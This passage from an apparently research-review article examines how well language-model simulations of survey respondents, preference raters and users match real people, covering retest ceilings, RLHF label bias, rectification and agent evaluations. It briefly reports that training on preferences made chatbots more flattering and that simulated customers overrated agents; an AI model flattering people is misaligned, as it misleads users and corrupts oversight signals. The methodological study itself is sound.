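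The strike in Venezuela took place after the model's training, which probably contributed to the error on that question. But the question also asked how much people had heard about the strike, and party loyalty doesn't predict that well. The operation in Iran was recent too, but opinions of it probably followed party lines more closely, and the error was about a fifth as large as for Venezuela.

Morris and colleagues compared each error with the error expected from a real poll of 1,000 people. The errors came close to this benchmark only on the questions about Congress and presidential approval. Party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variation in answers to these two questions, and thousands of published polls have asked about presidential approval. Familiarity, a relevant persona and leaked answers would all predict success on these questions, so the result does little to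 show which explanation is right.

When the researchers added a briefing on current news to the prompt, most answers became less accurate, because the simulated people all moved toward the national opinion it described.

Errors were larger in an earlier study with a wider range of topics. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put questions from outside researchers to 2,000 US adults and to a matched simulated sample. Across 52 questions about health care, education, technology and other topics, the average error was 14.5 points per option. With about six options per question, more than 40% of the simulated people would have had to change their answers to match the real respondents. The topics may not be the only reason for the larger errors, because the study also used an older model, GPT-5.2, and apparently asked it for a single answer from each person instead of probabilities.

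### Answers the model may have seen

Public surveys carry a particular risk that the models saw the answers in training. Maier and colleagues used a company's own surveys, so their models had probably not seen the answers. But if any of the products later went on sale, the training data could have included reviews of them.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues avoided the problem by questioning the model before anyone had published the human results. They asked Americans and GPT-5.4 to choose which of two lives they would prefer. Each life was a story of a few paragraphs, with randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. The first survey had 3,050 usable respondents. Four weeks later, 2,162 of them made more choices, including one they had seen before.

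| Compared with a person's choice | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. When it reasoned first, it reached 73% of the retest correlation. But the prompt contained nothing about the respondent, so the model could only predict what people typically prefer. A model that always identified the majority's preference, but was as inconsistent as GPT-5.4, would have an estimated correlation of 0.38 or 0.39. GPT-5.4 reached 86% of that correlation when answering directly and 91% when reasoning first.

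This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 learned typical preferences from ordinary text instead of copying survey results. It also fits the familiarity hypothesis, because people write a great deal about money, health and work. But the evidence doesn't extend to individuals' preferences, since telling GPT-5.4 a respondent's demographics and answers to eight attitude questions made no meaningful difference.

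A good score on one measure also didn't guarantee a good score on another, even with the same stories and people. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 predict choices, but direct answers gave better estimates of how much income people would trade for a longer life or less hardship at work. The direct estimates were within 50% of the human ones, while the estimates made with reasoning were off by 50% to 150%.

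### Running a transfer test

Only Abdel Haq and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues scored a simulator against people who had answered the same questions twice. The other studies therefore can't show how much of their simulators' error was unavoidable.

| Study | Subject | Human ceiling or other comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | Life choices | Retest after four weeks |
| Ahn and colleagues | Policy and other questions | Retest after about four weeks |
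| Maier and colleagues | Personal-care products | Split-sample correlation |
| Morris and colleagues, 2026 | US political opinion | Expected error of a 1,000-person poll |
| Ma and colleagues | Musical taste | Random resamples of the human survey |
| Suchecki and Florès | European attitudes | A range of assumed reliabilities |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* | US attitudes, international values | No ceiling; demographic predictions |
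| Ku and colleagues | Taiwanese politics | No ceiling; random forest |
| Pandey and Jajoo | Sunscreen in India | No ceiling; no reasons or shuffled reasons |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Soft drinks | No ceiling |
| Morris and colleagues, 2025 | US political opinion | No ceiling |

The split samples, resamples and expected polling errors are suitable only for judging averages.

A better test of whether a score carries over would have four parts:

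1. Hold out whole categories. Choose the model, prompt and reference statements using some categories, then test them unchanged on others. Holding out a few shampoos from a set of shampoos can't show whether the method works for insurance.
2. Change the subject and the population separately. Show the same products to people in two countries, and products from two categories to the same people. If accuracy falls only when the country changes, the product category isn't to blame.
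3. Include questions about things that happened or came on sale after the model's training. Run the simulation before publishing any human answers. Add older questions of the same type, so that a low score for the new ones doesn't just mean that they were harder.
4. Measure a human ceiling and a simple baseline in each field, with groups of about the same size everywhere.

The test should cover many categories, because the average score says little about the next category if scores vary widely. If n categories have an average score of M and a standard deviation of s, the 95% range for a new category is roughly

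M ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is a standard statistical multiplier that depends on n. Suppose a simulator averages 85% of the human ceiling across five categories, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The range for a sixth is 49% to 122%. With 20 categories it is still 59% to 111%, because more testing doesn't make the categories more alike. The formula also assumes that the new category resembles the ones tested, so it can't justify moving from groceries to surgical equipment.

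None of these studies tested a kind of product that didn't exist when the model was trained, or people who buy on behalf of a business. *When Synthetic Users Fail* combined 63 countries into a single accuracy score, which can't show how well a simulation works in countries where people write little online.

These are also cases where simulation would be especially useful, since Kinzinger and Hartmann list senior decision-makers among the people who are hardest to survey. But because they are hard to reach, the simulation is also hard to check. Suppose a company finds 30 business buyers and splits them into two groups of 15. If products' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and individual ratings vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 point, the two groups' averages will correlate at only 0.38. Even a perfect simulator would correlate at only 0.61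 with either group's averages. Asking the same 30 buyers about more products would give a more precise estimate of the simulator's score, but it wouldn't raise either correlation.

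## Simulated raters in preference data

Developers also want simulated raters to choose between two chatbot answers, a task that most of the studies so far did not test. Chat models learn partly from such choices, so a simulated rater's errors can change how a model behaves.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that the chosen ones tend to score higher. The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

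Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, give the standard formula for the second step, the Bradley–Terry model. If d is A's score minus B's score, then

probability that people choose A = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A lead of 0 means each answer wins half the time, a lead of 1 means A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. If 73% of the labels favor A, training pushes A's lead toward 1. The result is the same whether 73% of people always prefer A or everyone picks A 73% of the time.

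A simulated rater would replace the people in the first step. It could label pairs as a typical person would, or it could stand for a group. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), for example, models received a profile, such as a college-educated Asian woman aged 18 to 25 who lives in a city, and then judged whether a query was safe. A simulated rater could also stand for one user, which would let a developer personalize an assistant without asking that user to label anything. Only this last role requires matching a particular person's choices, so only it needs a same-person retest as its benchmark.

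### How often people repeat a preference

Few studies retest their annotators. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on language data and found that studies rarely report how well annotators agree with their own earlier labels.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports human test-retest reliability. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had notes about the participant's habits and recent life for only one of them. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

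The last column below, which is not in the study, applies the two-option ceiling formula from earlier.

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Retest agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68–80% |

A simulated rater that matched 75% of these choices would score 110% of human retest agreement. The ceiling could still be 80%, in which case the rater would have gained 25 of the 30 points available above random guessing.

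Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the 68% would run from 57% to 77%, and the highest possible ceiling would be between 68% and 87%. The real uncertainty is larger because only ten people made the comparisons. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has an interval of about −7 to 37 points, so these data don't establish that strong preferences are more stable, though they probably are.

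The 68% figure is probably slightly misleading. A participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as having changed, although they didn't reverse their choice. But strong preferences were overrepresented, making up 61% of the repeated pairs and only 43% of all the pairs on which participants had a preference. Weighting the rates for strong and slight preferences to match the full dataset gives 65%.

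The figure also shouldn't serve as a benchmark for other kinds of preference data. The researchers picked pairs that differed mainly in how they used personal information, which is a matter of taste. People are probably more consistent when one answer is wrong. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary reward model on pairs where people had chosen a clear winner, and the model picked that winner 87.5% of the time in math and 73.9% in coding. The ceiling for those math pairs is therefore probably well above 80%.

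### Conflicting scores for similar prompts

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger analysis of inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The paper uses embeddings to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counts a pair as inconsistent if its scores differ by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

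These figures come from similar prompts rather than identical repeats, so they do not show retest agreement of 80% and 64%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in harm, so people should have scored them differently. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

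Even those three pairs test people's sensitivity to wording as well as their consistency. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing the automatic shutdown. The second request is just as dangerous, but it sounds more like ordinary engineering.

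PRISM contains some exact repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of them. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so they can't be used to estimate how often people are consistent. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PRISM participants saw up to four answers side by side, so some scores may have changed because the competing answers were different.

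The researchers classified 25 of the 44 conflicts as non-attitudes, Converse's term for answers with no real opinion behind them. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems relevant. This classification relies heavily on the researchers' own view of which content could give someone a real preference. It still matters for simulation, because a score of 10, 50 or 100 for the same greeting gives a simulated rater no information about the person.

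### Noise and lasting disagreement

Raters could disagree because each person's answers are noisy or because they have lasting differences in what they want. Suppose 100 people compare a detailed answer with a short one. Seventy prefer the detailed answer, 30 prefer the short one, and each person picks their real favorite 90% of the time. The detailed answer then gets 66% of the labels. If we ask everyone again, 82% repeat their choice, and the minority is as consistent as the majority, but two different people agree only 55% of the time.

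Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the gap between the two rates measures the lasting part:

lasting disagreement = disagreement between different raters − disagreement of raters with themselves

In the example, the gap is 45% − 18%, or 27 percentage points. If all 100 people had the same taste and each chose the detailed answer 66% of the time, both rates would be 45% and the gap would be zero. The first set of labels would look identical in the two cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that no method can reliably distinguish such cases using only anonymous, one-off choices, but repeated choices from the same rater can.

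Repeating a question can't identify raters who have no preference and pick an answer because the form requires one. To measure how common this is, researchers have to let raters decline to choose.

Here is how different simulated raters would do on the example.

| Simulated rater | Matches the majority's labels | Matches the minority's labels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the detailed answer | 90% | 10% | 66% |
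| Picks the detailed answer 66% of the time | 63% | 37% | 55% |
| Knows each person's favorite | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The same person, asked again | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The first simulated rater reaches 80% of human retest agreement but gets the minority wrong nine times out of ten. The second gives each answer about as often as people do but assigns the answers to people at random.

A single reward model trained on all the human labels would also score the detailed answer higher, by about 0.66, so real labels alone don't protect the minority. But if the dataset records who chose what, a developer can later train separate reward models or let users choose a style. Labels from a simulator that always picks the detailed answer don't contain that information. They also make the preference look unanimous, so training keeps widening the score gap until something else stops it.

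A common way of calculating a ceiling has the same problem. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel plans, starts from the 71.7% agreement between different raters and derives a ceiling of 83.9% by assuming that every item has one right answer and that all disagreement is random error. In the example above, the same method would give a ceiling of 66%, even though a simulator given each person's favorite would reach 90%.

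Tests of whether a model can replace a human rater can have a similar weakness. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes several human labels for each item, replaces one with a model's label, and checks how much agreement falls. In the example, replacing one of three human labels with the rater that always picks the detailed answer would raise average agreement from 55% to 62%. Omar and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, where a model that followed the larger group usually passed. They therefore recommend testing each group separately when minority views matter, or also failing models that raise agreement too much.

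Their results on real data show why it is hard to make this distinction from agreement alone. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between model answers, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. The increase may be because Gemini is less noisy than a human rater, or because it sides with the majority where people have lasting differences. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, adding Gemini's labels lowered agreement from 0.20 to 0.14.

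People can be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, but chance-corrected agreement between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators weren't rating preferences, and one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but the pattern is what we would expect if annotators had lasting disagreements.

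Lasting disagreement between raters can come from misread instructions rather than different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some DICES-350 annotators had rated the whole conversation when the task was to rate only the final reply. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way each time will look reliable on a retest, and a simulator that reproduced their ratings perfectly would reproduce the misreading too. Asking some raters to explain their choices is therefore worthwhile before treating a stable minority as a group with different values.

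An average preference can be very stable whether or not a stable minority disagrees with it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people which of two placements of an advertisement they preferred, and estimated the average preferences from random halves of the data, with a reliability of about 0.97. The paper rightly warns that this figure is not a ceiling on human performance. In the example of the detailed and short answers, two large samples would both give the detailed answer about 66% of the vote, even though 30% of people prefer the short one.

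### Simulating one person's choices

The most direct test of simulated users in this setting is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM that invited 530 of the original participants back after two years. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which, then rated and ranked them. GPT-4o simulated 497 of the same people using their demographics, a description of their values and their own account of how an AI should behave. In one version it ranked the models after reading the person's real conversations, and in the other after holding its own.

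| Prediction of a person's favorite model | Accuracy | Share of human consistency | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 36% | 0% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 47% | 17% |
| Simulated user, the person's conversations | 40.1% | 58% | 34% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are not in the study. The human figure compares the ratings and the ranking that a person gave in one session, so it is not a retest. Participants could remember their ratings when they ranked the models, which would raise the figure, but the change in question type would lower it.

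The simulation predicted averages much better than it predicted individuals. The models' overall popularity in the simulation correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the human result, but a high correlation is easy to get with only four models, and the version that read the real conversations put the top two in the wrong order. The human results also imply that people ranked the most popular model first in about a third of trials, so always naming that model would have predicted individuals about as well as the simulated users who held their own conversations did.

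Some of the simulated users' errors came from the order in which they saw the models. After their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. People slightly favored the last model, ranking it best 29% of the time. Newer simulators may do better than GPT-4o, but it is still worth randomizing the order, which is easy to do.

Examples of a person's past judgments can help a model predict their judgments more than a description of the person can. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also choose "neutral". The prompt contained up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments, sometimes with their spoken explanations or a log of what they had clicked and read. Adding these raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the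 same model with no information about the annotator. That was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, so a typical gain would be smaller. Explanations helped most, while the logs often made the predictions worse.

The annotators who differed most from the consensus were harder to simulate. They may have had unusual but stable preferences that the model failed to learn, or their ratings may just have been noisier. A retest would distinguish these explanations, which matters if simulated raters are to represent minorities.

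The same ambiguity affects results for whole sets of pairs. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), scores from Llama-3.1-70B correlated with human preference scores at 0.43 across 500 pairs, but at 0.26 on the 300 pairs where people disagreed most. The model's scores may be less accurate on contested pairs. But human averages are also noisier when people disagree, so part of the drop would have happened even with a perfect model.

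It is unclear how much a developer would gain from accurately simulating each user. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on the pooled real preferences of PRISM participants and another that also adapted to each person. Two years later, participants rated the shared model 4.3 points above the original model on a 100-point scale, and the personalized one 5.8 points above it. Training on pooled preferences therefore accounted for about three quarters of the personalized model's improvement.

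### Keeping only the strong preferences

Because slight preferences were so unstable, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on the 291 of 821 judgments in which the participant had said "much better". The model predicted 72.8% of them, which the paper describes as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%.

Keeping only strong preferences raises both the reward model's accuracy and the best accuracy it could achieve. That best possible accuracy is between 74% and 85%, so the model may be up to 12 points short. Its measured accuracy of 73.9% comes from 46 comparisons, and the interval of 60% to 84% is too wide to tell whether the model is close to human consistency.

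After filtering, the score also no longer covers the 382 slight preferences or the 148 ties, which together are nearly two thirds of the data. If a reward model is right on 73% of strong preferences and 55% of slight ones, its accuracy on both together is 63%. A developer comparing two similar versions of a chatbot will mostly face close calls, so the 55% would be the relevant figure. The filter may also over-represent people who readily use the ends of a scale, whatever the strength of their opinions.

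Other filters can remove particular views. Discarding pairs on which raters disagree would remove cases like the detailed and short answers, where the disagreement is real. Discarding inconsistent raters can also change the verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward leniency. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a simulator that matched the filtered labels would imitate a stricter group than the researchers recruited.

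It is better to keep slight preferences and ties, and to report retest agreement and simulator accuracy separately for each. A developer can still give slight preferences less weight in training.

### Training on simulated labels

A simulated rater's accuracy doesn't determine what a reward model will learn from its labels. In a 2024 evaluation, Yan and colleagues found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and a group of AI annotators about 64%. Whether that 6-percentage-point difference matters depends on the kinds of errors the annotators made.

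Random errors are fairly harmless. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time and a simulated rater flips a quarter of the labels at random, A still wins 65% of the time. A's lead over B in the reward model shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but the order stays the same, and more labels will make up for the noise. The position bias in *PRISM-X* would also act like random noise if the developer randomized the order of the answers.

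Errors that favor one kind of answer are much worse, because more labels only make the reward model more confident in them. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared people and models on the same 291 pairs. The table shows how often each chose the answer that used personal notes. The last column, which is not in the study, gives the average lead that a reward model would learn for those answers if its only input were whether an answer used the notes.

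| Who chose | Chose the answer with notes | Lead for using notes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45.0% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.2, asked to predict the user's choice | 67.2% | +0.72 |
| Skywork, an existing reward model | 81.1% | +1.46 |

A developer who trained on GPT-5.2's labels would reward the assistant for bringing up personal details, even though these users on average slightly preferred answers without them. GPT-5.2 had the same notes about the user, so missing information doesn't explain the error. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a similar bias. Three people judged about 20% of a user's attributes relevant to a given prompt, while language models labeled 40% to 60% as relevant.

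The usual score would have partly hidden this problem. GPT-5.2 matched 58.1% of the participants' choices, which is 79% of the retest agreement. Always choosing the answer without notes would have matched 55.0%. Choosing the answer with notes for pairs written by GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5, and the answer without notes for pairs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have matched 64%. This last rule depends on having seen the results, but it uses no information about the user or the text.

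Some training sets assume that people prefer personalized answers. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) created 10,000 training pairs by having a model answer with and without a user profile, and always labeled the answer with the profile as better. The resulting reward model did better on tests of personalization. But when participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers from models given ordinary instructions to use notes where relevant, they preferred the answer with notes 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. The two studies used different profiles and prompts, so the same split might not hold for the 10,000 pairs, but the result shows that developers can't safely assume the personalized answer is the better one.

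The reward model that reached 72.8% in the memory study needed only a small number of human labels. It was a simple regression on 12 features, such as an answer's length, its number of headings and whether its assumptions about the user were justified. In each test, it was trained on roughly 230 human judgments and predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data. Language models proposed the features and scored many of them, but human choices determined each feature's weight. This was a better use of the language model than asking it to choose the winner.

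A simulated rater can agree with people, even perfectly, because it shares a bias that the developer would rather not train into the model. In *PRISM-X*, training on real preferences made models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. The simulated users favored flattery about as much as people did. Retesting people won't reveal this problem, because they repeat their biases as well as their considered preferences.

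## Deciding when simulated judgments can stand in for people

A simulator that reaches 90% of the human benchmark can be too inaccurate for one decision, while one that reaches 60% is good enough for another. We also need to know how far off the simulated result could be and whether an error of that size would change the decision.

### Noise averages out, but shared bias doesn't

Suppose a developer wants to know how users would rate a chatbot on a five-point scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. If n randomly chosen people rate it, their average has an expected squared error of 1 ÷ n, so asking more people makes it more accurate. Simulated users, however, can share a bias. If the underlying model likes long answers, for example, all of them may tend to overrate a wordy chatbot. With an average bias of 0.3 points and the same spread as people, m simulated users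 have an expected squared error of

0.3² + 1 ÷ m

| Number of answers | Squared error, people | Squared error, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.181 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0901 |

With a bias of 0.3 points, the squared error never falls below 0.09, so even an unlimited number of simulated users is only as accurate as about 11 people (1 ÷ 0.09). A simulator with a bias of 0.1 points would be as accurate as 100 people, and one with a bias of 0.5 only as accurate as four. These are illustrative calculations, not published results. The usual margin of error doesn't include bias, because it measures only noise. With 10,000 simulated users, it would be ±0.02 points around an average that is wrong by 0.3.

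As with product rankings, a bias that affects two chatbots equally doesn't change how they compare, but this bias would change the comparison if one chatbot wrote longer answers than the other. The table also assumes a random sample of people, and volunteers from an online panel can share a bias too. It is therefore fair to compare the simulated judgments with the human study that the developer would actually run.

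Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate this kind of equivalence from real data. They take questions that people have already answered, simulate answers to each one, and compute a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers. As k grows, the interval narrows around the model's average and eventually misses the human average. In their example, 40% of people would answer yes but the model answers yes 60% of the time, and the interval misses the human average by the time k reaches about 18. They find the largest k for which the intervals, widened using a safety factor, still cover the human average on nearly all the questions. They then divide that k by the same factor to get the model's effective human sample size.

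Of the eight models, GPT-4o did best on 385 opinion questions, with an effective sample of about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models simulated students, all eight had effective samples of about 20 people or fewer. A survey of 20 students has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points when estimating the share who can solve a problem. The newest of these models was GPT-5 mini, so current models may do better. The measure is also stricter than the calculation above, because the questions with the largest errors mostly determine the result.

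### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Rectification uses a small human sample to estimate the bias and remove it:

rectified average = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Suppose a company simulates ratings for 10,000 customers, and they average 4.0. It also collects real ratings from a random 100 of these customers. The real ratings average 3.5, while the simulated ratings for the same 100 people average 3.8. The simulated ratings are 0.3 too high in this sample, so the rectified average is 4.0 − 0.3 = 3.7. This is higher than the human average of 3.5 because the simulation suggests that the 100 people are a little harder to please than customers in general.

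Rectification removes the bias on average, however large it is, if the human sample is random and the company hasn't tuned the simulator on the same answers. But it measures the gap on only 100 people, so their noise carries over into the result. Hullman and colleagues describe an improved version that gives the simulated answers a weight, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, n human answers are worth

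n ÷ (1 − r²)

human answers, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. In Twin-2K-500, r was about 0.23, so 100 human answers would be worth about 106. This figure is also a calculation from the formula and not a published result.

Ahn and colleagues found that the simulated answers in Twin-2K-500 typically had 0.58 times the standard deviation of the human ones. With that spread and a correlation of 0.23, rectification without the weight would make 100 human answers only as informative as about 93 used alone, so the company would do better to ignore the simulation.

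Noise in the human answers limits how much rectification can help. Even if a simulator reached the noise ceiling for Twin-2K-500 (r = 0.78), rectification would make 100 human answers only as informative as about 258 without it. A company wouldn't need the 100 people if it knew its simulator was unbiased, but it would have to ask people to find that out.

Published gains are larger than 6% but still modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two large social surveys, starting from 100 human answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that they also found that better prompts, fine-tuning and rectification complement one another. This makes sense, because better prompts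 and fine-tuning can raise r.

A correction to the overall average can make the results for particular groups worse. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite a case from Krsteski and colleagues in which an overall correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% and reduced it for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7%. For example, suppose a simulator overrates a product by 0.1 points for women and 0.5 points for men, and the sample has equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average bias of 0.3 makes the overall figure right, but the women's average is now 0.2 points too low, twice the original error. A company that will make separate decisions about women and men needs enough human answers from each group to correct each group's results separately.

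### Trust, correct or abandon

Tigre and Souto offer a procedure for deciding whether to trust a simulated panel, correct it or abandon it. They separate two problems. The panel may have the wrong mix of customers, such as too many young people in cities, which reweighting can help correct. The model may also overstate how much these people like the product, and reweighting cannot fix that.

Tigre and Souto's first check compares the personas with the company's real customers. If reweighting the panel to match the customers would leave less than 1% of its effective size, the company should abandon it. In the second check, the company asks several models the same questions and abandons the panel if they rank the customer groups very differently. Neither check uses human answers, so passing both can't justify trusting the panel. To justify trust, the company has to survey real people and compute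 the slope of real answers on simulated ones for each group. A slope of 1 means that a one-point difference between simulated answers corresponds to a one-point difference between real ones. Tigre and Souto accept slopes from 0.5 to 1.5.

In an invented example, a company surveys 200 customers about a cleaning product. The slope is 1.12 for urban women aged 25 to 34, so the company can trust the simulation for them. The slope is 0.73 for suburban men aged 35 to 44, so the company should correct their results if it has the necessary records. The slope is 0.48 for rural women over 55, so the company should rely on the survey alone for them.

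A slope, like a correlation, does not reflect a constant bias, so researchers need to check the average gap separately. Tigre and Souto say their thresholds are only defaults, and they apply them inconsistently. In the cleaning-product example, they abandon the panel at a slope of 0.48, but for high-income shoppers in Twin-2K-500, they choose to "correct" the panel at slopes between 0.21 and 0.28.

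The correction requires a list of everyone the company invited to the survey, including those who didn't reply, with a simulated answer for each. It combines a model of who replies with a model of what they would answer. In simulations, the average error was below 0.03 on the outcome scale if either model was right. But when only the model of the answers was right, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 88% to 94% of the time.

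The correction fails if people's decision to reply depends on the missing answer itself, even after accounting for everything else the company knows about them. If unhappy customers ignore the survey, for example, the gap between human and simulated answers among those who reply doesn't apply to those who don't. In the simulations, this produced an error of about 0.23, and the intervals almost never contained the true value. Tigre and Souto also hid some of the real answers in the ANES election survey to test whether the method could recover the average. It worked well when the choice of which answers to hide depended only on known facts, but when it depended on the answers themselves, estimates of people's feelings toward the two parties were off by 5.3 to 5.7 points on a 100-point scale.

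The procedure supported trusting the simulated answers in the Twin-2K-500 pricing study. Simulated people bought 43.1% of the time and real people 44.1%, with slopes between 0.80 and 0.93. But the same simulator had slopes of only 0.25 to 0.37 on two tests of reasoning errors, one of which measures how much an irrelevant number influences people's estimates. Tigre and Souto therefore limit trust to a single combination of question type, model version, prompt, population and time.

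Checking a single question this thoroughly is rarely worthwhile. Even if the true bias were zero, the company would need about 400 people to show that it was below 0.1 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1. Those people's answers would already give the company a human average with a standard error of 0.05. Hullman and colleagues similarly ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the bias still needs the simulation.

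Validating simulated judgments saves money mainly when a company can apply the results to many later questions. If simulated averages on similar past questions were typically off by 0.3 points, the average for a new question should have a margin of error of about ±0.6, and simulating more people won't reduce it. That margin may be too small if the subject or population changes, since simulations that are accurate in one setting are often less accurate in another.

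### Exploring and confirming

Many studies show that a model's answers match people's in one setting, then treat the two as interchangeable in a related setting. Hullman and colleagues accept this for many tasks in exploratory research, which looks for promising ideas, but argue that it can't provide the guarantees needed for confirmatory research, which tests a claim.

One reason is the risk, described earlier, that the model saw the test material in training. Another is that even small errors can distort a conclusion if they are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose a model slightly overestimates donations by Democrats and underestimates donations by Republicans. Its overall average could be right while its estimate of the difference between the parties is wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but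 an analysis based on them had a bias of about 30%, and the analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The case for simulation is strong in exploratory work. A team can quickly and cheaply try hundreds of versions of a question or product before paying anyone to answer. Simulation also avoids exposing people to a half-trained chatbot. Even a mediocre simulator can help a team choose what to test. Suppose a team has ten ideas whose true scores follow a normal distribution. On average, the team would pick an idea 1.54 standard deviations above the mean if it used a perfect test, 0.77 above if it used a simulator whose scores correlate with the true ones at only 0.5, and no better than the mean if it chose at random.

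Screening works better when researchers rank ideas than when they test whether each simulated effect is statistically significant. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which Cui and colleagues used LLMs to replicate 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. If 20 of 200 ideas work, a simulation with those rates would approve about 16 of the 20 good ideas and 149 of the 180 bad ones. About 10% of the approved ideas would work, the same share as before screening.

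A later human test will catch bad ideas that pass the screening, but nobody will notice good ideas that the simulator rejected, so it is worth including a few low-ranked ideas in that test.

### Simulated users in evaluations

Developers use simulated users both to talk to an AI agent and to rate it afterwards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested both uses on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. The study had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Its index runs from 0 to 100 and combines the customers' behavior, the agent's success rate and the ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

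The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with real people. They also rated the agent too favorably. GPT-5.1's overall ratings, for example, were too high by 18% of the scale.

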